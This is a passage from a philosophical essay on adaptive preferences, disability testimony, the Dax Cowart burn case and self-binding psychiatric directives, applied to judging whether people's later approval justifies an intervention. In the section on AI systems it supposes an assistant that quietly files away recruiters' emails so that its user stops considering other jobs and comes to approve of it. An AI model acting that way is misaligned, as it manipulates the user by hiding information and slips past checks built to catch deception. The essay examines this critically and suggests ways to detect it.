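### How Elster, Nussbaum and Khader separate suspect preferences from ordinary ones

Everyone adjusts to limits, often sensibly. As a child, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she was presumably right to give this up. Anyone who wants to discount some preferences as adaptive therefore needs a way to avoid discounting the harmless ones.

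In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster looks at how a preference formed. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster considers a preference suspect if it comes from an unconscious process that relieves the frustration of wanting something unattainable, usually by making that thing seem worse. He accepts two other kinds of change. A person can deliberately train herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics recommended, or can learn from experience that she didn't like what she used to want. One clue is that a sour-grapes preference tends to reverse when the option becomes available again, while a preference learned from experience usually lasts.

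Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) looks at what the person has settled for. She lists ten central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, such as being in good health, being safe from assault, and seeking work on an equal basis with others. Being content without one of them doesn't show that a person can do without it. One example is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Women there did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest. The list protects options that people may choose not to use, as when someone with plenty of food fasts.

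In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and her conditions improved. Khader doesn't assume that such a person is irrational or unable to run her own life. For example, a woman may eat less than her husband because she has correctly worked out that she would lose his support if she demanded more.

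### A worker with nowhere else to go

Suppose Rosa packs boxes in a warehouse and wants to become a nurse. The owner predicts she will be content to stay if she has no alternative. He gets every other employer in town to agree not to hire his staff, then buys the local nursing college and closes it. Three years later Rosa says she likes her job. When she finds out what the owner did, she says it was for the best, so his forecast that she would endorse it was correct.

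Elster would need to know what happened in those three years. If Rosa gradually came to think of nursing as dirty, thankless work without learning anything new about it, her preference is suspect. Her preference is not suspect if she saw that she was stuck and decided to make the best of it, or if her cousin became a nurse and told her how miserable the shifts were. She could give the same answers to a survey in all three cases.

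Nussbaum could judge Rosa's situation without this history. Rosa can't seek work on an equal basis with others, and her being content doesn't make that acceptable. If the warehouse is safe and pays decently, Nussbaum's list gives a reason to object to Rosa being unable to leave the job, but not to her liking it.

Khader's verdict depends on what the job is like. If the lifting is ruining Rosa's back, her wish to stay conflicts with basic flourishing, and the next step is to find out whether she would still want to stay if the college reopened and other employers could hire her. If the job is a good one, her preference isn't inappropriately adaptive, even though the owner produced it by removing every alternative. That doesn't excuse the owner, who still deprived her of a career and interfered with her freedom to work elsewhere, whatever she now thinks of the job.

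### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

The strongest objection to all three accounts is that outsiders can use them to dismiss whatever oppressed people say. Sen writes that someone at the bottom of an unequal order may accept it and become "an implicit accomplice". Once others have described a person this way, she will find it hard to be believed, because they count her complaints as evidence of oppression and her silence as evidence of how deep it goes.

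Uma Narayan objected to Western feminists' descriptions of women elsewhere as dupes of patriarchy. She discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled in public. They disliked some of the restrictions, such as the limits on their education and movement, but valued the respectability and security they gained. They had made a bargain when they had few good options, and someone who treated their views as mere conditioning would have missed both what they wanted to change and what they wanted to keep.

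Sen has a partial answer. In a society that keeps skilled work for men, many people may believe that women are bad at it, but living there doesn't force anyone to believe this, and some people won't. Critics can therefore come from inside the society. In Rosa's case, it would be better to ask the other packers than an economist from the capital. But this only helps if some of them disagree with her, and even then we have to decide whom to believe.

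### Barnes on disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes is disabled, and in *Confessions of a Bitter Cripple* (2015), Barnes says she hadn't expected to feel so angry when she began to work more on the subject. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Barnes examines how philosophers treat disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are. They often classify these statements as adaptive preferences and so give them little weight. She developed her argument further in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). It goes roughly as follows:

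1. The usual reasons for calling the preference adaptive are that disability limits a person's options and that she has got used to it.
2. In a prejudiced society, being gay also limits a person's options, and many gay people are glad to be gay.
3. Nobody sensible concludes that their gladness is adaptive and doesn't count.
4. The different treatment of disabled people must therefore rest on a belief that disability, unlike being gay, is bad in itself.
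5. Whether disability is bad in itself is exactly what the disabled person and her critic disagree about, so the critic can't use the label as evidence.

The argument is most damaging to a test like Nussbaum's. Her list includes being able to use the senses, so on a strict reading a blind woman who is happy to be blind has settled for too little, whatever she says. Elster's account is less exposed, because we could in principle find out whether she formed her view by belittling what she couldn't have. Many people who are blind from birth never wanted to see, so they had no frustration to relieve.

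One reply to Barnes is that calling a preference "adaptive" can mean either that the person is wrong about what is good for her or only that her contentment is a bad guide to what others owe her. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well, and the town should still put a ramp at the library even if she says she no longer minds the steps. Calling her preference adaptive in the second sense doesn't question her judgment about her own life. The distinction is useful, but it answers only part of Barnes's concern. If the town considered funding research into a cure that she doesn't want, it would need to know whether she is right about her own life.

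Other critics reject Barnes's view of disability itself, which is that being disabled is a difference that doesn't by itself make a person worse off. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that she can't adequately explain why it is wrong to cause a disability. In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says that they have badly misunderstood her position and overlooked what is distinctive about the evidence in debates on disability. She had already denied, in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), that her view makes it permissible to cause disability or to withhold treatment for it, though she thinks it does support treating disabled people as a legitimate minority group. Her denial is plausible, since there are reasons not to interfere with someone's body even when doing so wouldn't leave her worse off.

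Someone can fully believe a disabled person's testimony without accepting that it would have justified making her disabled. Similarly, one can condemn the Fratellini father without doubting his elderly son's praise for clowning. Howard did discount that praise, and Barnes could fairly ask why the son's word is less reliable than anyone else's.

### Raising approval by removing options

In the earlier persuasion experiments, an AI changed people's minds by arguing with them. The warehouse owner instead changes what Rosa compares her job with, which can happen in two ways.

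In the simpler one, she stops thinking about nursing but doesn't think any less of it. Suppose her satisfaction, from 0 to 10, is

5 + (value of her job) − (value of the best alternative she has in mind)

Packing is worth 6 to her and nursing is worth 8, so at first her satisfaction is 3. Once nursing is no longer an option, she compares packing with unemployment, which is worth 2, and her satisfaction rises to 9. The owner could then cut her pay until the job was worth only 4, and her satisfaction would still be 7. Real people don't follow a formula, but the example shows how the owner could make the job worse and receive higher ratings for it.

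Asking Rosa to rank the two jobs would show what had happened, because she would still put nursing first. Sen points out that comparing a person's satisfaction at two times can give a different answer from asking her to rank her situations at those times. Someone may rank her present situation above her earlier one, and have ranked them the same way back then, yet be less satisfied now because she gets less out of everything. Rosa, by contrast, is more satisfied now even though she ranks her current job below nursing. Sen also sees nothing odd in a person saying that she still values something but has learned to be happy without it.

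Sour grapes are harder to detect, because Rosa's opinion of nursing has fallen too. If she now values it at 4, she will rank packing first and mean it. The forecaster could compare this with what she said before the college closed, but an honest change of mind would look the same. The three accounts therefore give the forecaster different things to check:

| Account | What to check | Can Rosa's own testimony settle it? |
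|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether she changed her mind because nursing became unattainable, or through learning or a deliberate effort | No, because the process he describes is unconscious |
| Nussbaum | Her safety, her pay and whether other employers may hire her | She can describe these facts, but her contentment doesn't excuse them |
| Khader | Whether the job harms her, and whether she would change her mind in better conditions | Partly, once the conditions have improved |

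Elster's check is the most likely to override Rosa. She may give good reasons for preferring the warehouse, but people can also give good reasons for choices they never made, as the experiments with switched photographs found. At some point the forecaster would have to tell her that he knows better than she does why she prefers it. Nussbaum's check avoids this because it concerns the warehouse and the town, not Rosa's mind. But it requires her to accept a list that somebody else wrote, and she might reject part of it.

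Khader's check respects Rosa's testimony most, because she gives the final answer. Some evidence suggests that better conditions change what people say. In Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, which Sen describes, most said that their families treated them better because they earned money, and many thought that women should have an independent income. But women who already thought this may have been more likely to look for work. Khader's phrase "might be persuaded" also carries a risk, because a campaigner who spends a week convincing Rosa that she hates the warehouse has produced a preference too.

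It would be better to restore the options and leave her alone for a while. Suppose the owner treated 100 workers the same way, and 80 of them endorse it while they have nowhere else to go. The college then reopens, the other employers start hiring again, and six months later only 45 still think he was right. Someone deciding whether to treat another 100 workers this way should not rely on the 80. The 45 is better evidence, though not perfect, because a woman of 50 may reasonably feel that it is too late to train as a nurse, and others will have made friends at the warehouse. Where an option can't be restored, as with the clown's legs or a stroke survivor's speech, nobody can run this check.

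Before acting, the forecaster can list the options that the intervention would remove, which doesn't require anyone to doubt her own mind. If the list is long, he should expect approval to rise simply because those options are gone, and give the forecast less weight. He can't tell from the list how much less, and it shouldn't be his only consideration, since useful interventions can also remove options. Taking a drunk friend's car keys removes the option of driving, for example, but the friend gets it back in the morning and can then judge the decision with that option available.

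### AI systems that narrow the choice

Research on AI mostly mentions adaptive preferences in passing, as one of several reasons not to rely on preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that an AI that follows the preferences revealed by people's behaviour may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. For example, if women in a town seldom look at engineering jobs, a careers assistant might stop showing them any. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a broader case against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment.

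*Constructive Alignment* comes closer to Rosa's situation. Kanwal and Tran argue that if an AI's only standard is whether it satisfies people's preferences, nothing distinguishes an AI that respects their agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that an AI acting for a person might pursue her stated aim while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. Both works argue about what could happen, and neither measures how often it does.

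The assistant that held the resignation letter could easily do something like this. Suppose it also screens its user's email and predicts that messages from recruiters will unsettle her. It files them where she won't look. After a year she has stopped thinking about other jobs, has come to like her own more, and says the assistant was right to hold the letter. The assistant hasn't lied to her or tried to persuade her of anything, so a check for false claims or manipulative arguments would find nothing.

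Her case would be easier to check than Rosa's, because the assistant could keep a record of every message it hid. The developer could have it show her the messages before asking whether she approves, though some of the jobs will no longer be available by then. She might approve of the held letter but object to the hidden mail, so the developer should ask about them separately.

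## Dax Cowart: glad to be alive, opposed to the treatment

On 25 July 1973, Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, went with his father to look at some land in East Texas. Afterwards their car wouldn't start. They didn't know that a propane pipeline was leaking beneath them, and when the engine finally sparked, the gas exploded. According to The New York Times' *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), Cowart ran almost half a mile through the flames and asked the farmer who met him for a gun so that he could end his suffering. His father died in an ambulance.

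The fire burned about two thirds of Cowart's body. He lost both eyes, most of his nose and ears, and all his fingers except part of one thumb. To disinfect the burns, staff lowered him into a tank of bleach solution. He said this felt like alcohol on raw flesh, even after heavy doses of morphine. He repeatedly told his doctors to stop and let him die. They treated him for 14 months, with his mother's consent.

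In 1996 Cowart discussed the case in public with Robert Burt, a law professor at Yale, and they published the transcript as *Confronting Death* (1998). Cowart said the hospital didn't call in a psychiatrist until he had been there almost a year, and then only to have him declared incompetent. The psychiatrist, Robert White, found him competent, and so did a second one, but the treatment continued. Cowart couldn't easily get legal help. Staff wouldn't let him use the telephone at the nurses' station, and a letter he dictated to a nurse for his uncle ended up in his doctor's file.

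For years after he went home, he was depressed and slept badly, and he tried to kill himself twice. He said it took about seven years for life to become really worth living. He earned a law degree in 1986, studying from recordings because he could not see or read Braille, and in 1998 he won a $7.5 million verdict for a paralysed client. In the discussion with Burt, he said he felt happier than most people.

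### Three different forecasts

A doctor who predicted in 1973 that Cowart would one day be glad to be alive would have been right. But the doctor could have tried to predict Cowart's later answers to at least three questions, and Cowart did not answer them all the same way.

| What a forecaster might ask | What Cowart said later |
|---|---|
| Will he be glad to be alive? | Yes, but only after about seven years |
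| Will he say that the treatment was worth the pain? | Unclear |
| Will he say that the doctors were right to override him? | No |

The answer to the first question depends on when he was asked. A researcher who visited him in 1976 would probably have concluded that the forecast had failed. If either of his suicide attempts had succeeded, he would have been among the patients nobody could ask.

Burt asked Cowart whether he would tell a new patient that the seven hard years now felt worth it. Cowart said that would be the honest thing to do, but that when he thought about going through that kind of pain again, he knew he wouldn't want to. These answers are compatible, since a person can value what he has and still be unwilling to suffer that way again to get it. Also, Burt asked about the years of recovery, which is not quite the same as asking about the months in the burn ward.

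Cowart answered the third question at the end of a 1984 documentary, where he said that he was enjoying life and that "it was wrong to force me". He added that even if he had known he would reach this point, he would have wanted the choice to be his alone. In 1996 an audience member asked whether he was glad that the doctors had fought his request to die. He said no. He was grateful only that they had honestly believed they were acting in his interest, which did not amount to consenting to what they did. Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that Cowart held the same view of patients' autonomy for several decades.

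Cowart admitted that in 1973 he had been wrong about the life he could have. But he thought that freedom has to include the right to make wrong choices, and that excusing the doctors because he was now happy would mean accepting that the end justifies the means. So a correct "yes" to the first question doesn't settle the third. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients who refuse treatment will later be glad to be alive, and that 60 of those 90 will also say the doctors were right to override them. If the other ten all disapprove of being overridden, the endorsement forecast is 60 per cent. A hospital that reports 90 per cent has measured outcome approval.

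The doctors might have had some other justification, but anyone who relied on his later endorsement would have to accept that it never came.

### The case for treating him

The defenders' case is strongest for the first weeks. Gerrek (2018), in *Getting Past Dax*, argues that discussions of burn care rely too much on Cowart's case, and describes another patient, Andrea Rubin. In 2014 a car fire burned 58 per cent of Rubin's body. Doctors kept her sedated for about two months while her friends begged them to let her die and her father consented to treatment. Rubin says her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but that the doctors would have been wrong to listen to them. She thinks she couldn't make medical decisions until weeks after the sedation ended, and she doubts patients with burns like hers and Cowart's can do so early on.

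Other survivors say similar things. Gerrek cites a study of people interviewed two to nine years after burns covering an average of 61 per cent of their bodies. All of them thought informed consent had been unrealistic at first, and none thought withdrawing treatment would have been right in their own case. *Medical Decision Making in the Burn Unit* (Gerrek, Lambrix and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with five of 20 eligible patients. All five had struggled to make their own decisions for weeks or months, and none thought the burn team had been inappropriately paternalistic.

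Cowart said "I want to die," but Charles Baxter, who oversaw much of his care, didn't believe he really wanted to. Baxter compared him to a child who says no to an injection and then holds out his arm. In an interview that Gerrek quotes, Cowart conceded that a physician probably can't ever be absolutely sure that a patient's wish to die will last.

This evidence makes a good case for treating a badly burned patient first and asking later. It is much less relevant to a patient who has been refusing for almost a year and whom two psychiatrists have found competent. Rubin never refused treatment, and one of the five interviewed patients said he hadn't wanted to make any decisions and had put himself in the team's hands. Their approval doesn't show what patients think when doctors override a sincere refusal. The interviews also leave out everyone who died, and the 15 eligible patients who weren't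 interviewed may have had different opinions.

Goff, Greenway and Huberman (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, describe burn patients who want to live but refuse particular treatments because of pain or anxiety. Repeated refusals can endanger their recovery. Overriding these refusals is easier to justify than overriding Cowart's. A nurse who presses such a patient to let staff turn her in bed can appeal to what the patient wants now, without predicting what she will want next year. Cowart's doctors couldn't do this, because his refusals were consistent with his wish to die.

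### How long may a doctor ask for?

Burt agreed with Cowart that the final decision belongs to the patient. He asked when the doctor must stop arguing and do as the patient says. He thought a doctor should ask for the patient's reasons, dispute them if necessary, and request time to deal with them.

Burt worried about Cowart's reasons for refusing treatment, because he suspected that Cowart had come into the hospital with an able-bodied person's fears of disability and had met few disabled people who could have corrected them. Cowart had been proud of his physical ability, and in 1974 he told White that he did not want to live as "a blind and a cripple". His mother remembered him saying that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner.

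Cowart answered that pain had been his main reason and that his future quality of life had mattered much less. This doesn't fit well with what he told White, which was that blindness was a big factor. Perhaps he gave the pain more weight in later years, once he knew he had been wrong about the life ahead of him. Whichever mattered more, the doctors could have tried something besides force, such as introducing him to blind people with jobs or controlling his pain better, which he later learned had been possible.

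One episode suggests that this might have worked. Cowart had refused an operation on his hands because earlier surgery had been so painful. A medical student who came to talk with him every day asked why, and eventually persuaded him to speak to the director of the burn ward. The director promised as much pain relief as he could safely give. Cowart agreed, and the director kept his word. Cowart said that with less pain and much better support, he might have accepted the rest of the treatment too.

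Cowart and Burt disagreed mainly about how much time a doctor may ask the patient for. Cowart said that in his pain "one hour was an eternity", and he would have allowed no more than a day. Without severe pain he would accept weeks or even months, but not years. He feared that doctors would always use all the time the rules allowed. Burt said he wanted time chiefly to relieve the pain, and that if he tried and failed, the patient could say that was enough. Neither position supports 14 months of forced treatment. Burt's request for time doesn't depend on a forecast of approval, because the patient gives his answer at the end of the conversation and the doctor has to accept it.

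### Authorising treatment in advance

Some people with an episodic illness ask doctors, while they are well, to override the refusal of treatment they expect to make when they are ill. The document that records this request is called a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract, after Odysseus's order to his crew to keep him tied to the mast.

Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe "Jessica", a mother of two with bipolar disorder, an illness that brings episodes of mania and depression with healthier periods between them. She was about to start a new job and didn't want another manic episode to cost her it. She knew that when she is manic she may refuse hospital, and that she stops taking one of her drugs because it makes her gain weight. In the English project that she joined, a directive works like this:

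1. While she is well, she writes down when she wants doctors to assess her for compulsory admission.
2. She describes how she thinks, speaks and behaves once she has lost the capacity to decide about treatment.
3. She lists what is likely to go wrong if nobody admits her.
4. When the signs appear, two doctors and a specialist, often a social worker, examine her and decide whether to detain her. The directive informs their decision but does not legally bind them.

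Jessica relapsed while her directive was in place. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that her experience supports using directives to increase a patient's autonomy. But she is one patient, and she was keen to publicise the idea.

The Netherlands gives self-binding directives legal force. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that an independent physician must first confirm that the person has the capacity to write one. The directive must specify the circumstances that trigger treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum length and the conditions under which it must stop.

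### What people with bipolar disorder think

The best survey evidence comes from *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) and a later analysis of the same survey, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it. Support was 82 per cent among the 565 who gave usable reasons, but people who were neutral seldom gave reasons, so 77 per cent is the better figure.

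Of the supporters who gave reasons, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that, looking back at their last detention, they would agree with self-binding, although their views at the time had been very different. Opponents often said that a decision made during an episode is still a real decision. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but doubted any psychiatrist would believe it.

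The survey has serious limits. The invitation went to 20,134 people on a charity's mailing list, and fewer than 6 per cent completed either this questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. The question began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Only about a third of those who gave reasons had ever been compulsorily detained, so most were judging something they had not been through. But detention was more common among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent), which suggests that support doesn't come mainly from people who don't know what compulsion is like.

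### Objections

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*. The most common reason given for the directives was that they promote the patient's autonomy (38 articles), and the most common reason against was that they diminish it (26). Fifteen articles contained doubts about why a person's past wishes should outrank her present ones. Sun's argument about the rope swing raises the same problem, because if a refusal cancels earlier permission, doctors who follow the directive are treating the patient without her consent, even if they are right to do so.

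The usual answer is that the directive should apply only when the patient has lost the capacity to decide. *Consent in flux* (2026), a paper on brain implants, argues that an earlier agreement shouldn't automatically override a competent person who has since changed her mind. But this restriction could rule out using a directive when it is most useful, early in an episode, because the patient may still have capacity then. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) notes that supporters usually intend the contracts to apply when the patient is most likely still competent. Even the person who wrote the directive may be unsure when it should take effect. One Dutch patient said it is hard to tell ordinary excitement from the start of mania.

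Thirteen of the articles also warned that others might pressure a patient into accepting treatment, and a survey respondent with a controlling family feared what a permanent commitment could lead to. Involving a neutral person, such as a trained former patient, when the patient writes the directive would help.

Directives also fail for practical reasons. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had directives and 13 professionals for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). One patient's directive asked that she be given medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward didn't hear about it for a week. Legal approval can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop within days. The patients generally valued their directives, but they had chosen to write them, which few people in the Netherlands have done.

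### What a directive adds to a forecast

Even a perfect forecast of Cowart's later happiness would have lacked the personal authorisation and the limits on treatment that a good directive contains. Jessica asked in advance to be treated even if she later refused, so her doctors don't have to infer permission from a prediction that she will be glad. A Dutch directive also has to say what the treatment is and when it must end, but a prediction that Cowart would be glad to be alive set no limit on how much pain his doctors could inflict or for how many months.

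The third is a way to revoke it. Under most definitions, a patient can't cancel a directive during the crisis it was written for, so she has to do so between episodes, while she has capacity. If she sincerely changes her mind during an episode, she may find that nobody believes her. Cowart could not revoke a forecast at any time. If he had signed a directive before the explosion asking doctors to save him whatever he said, his competent refusal in 1974 should have cancelled it.

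But Cowart would have had little basis for writing one. Jessica had been manic several times and had seen the consequences, so she knew what she was asking doctors to override. Hardly anyone can know in advance what months of treatment for severe burns will be like.

The user with the resignation letter is better placed to give her assistant a standing order to hold late-night email, because she has probably been tired and angry at one in the morning before. She could withdraw the order on any calm afternoon, but she would also have to decide whether to let herself withdraw it at one in the morning, when she is upset but still competent. If she allows that, the assistant can only remind her of the order and then send the letter.
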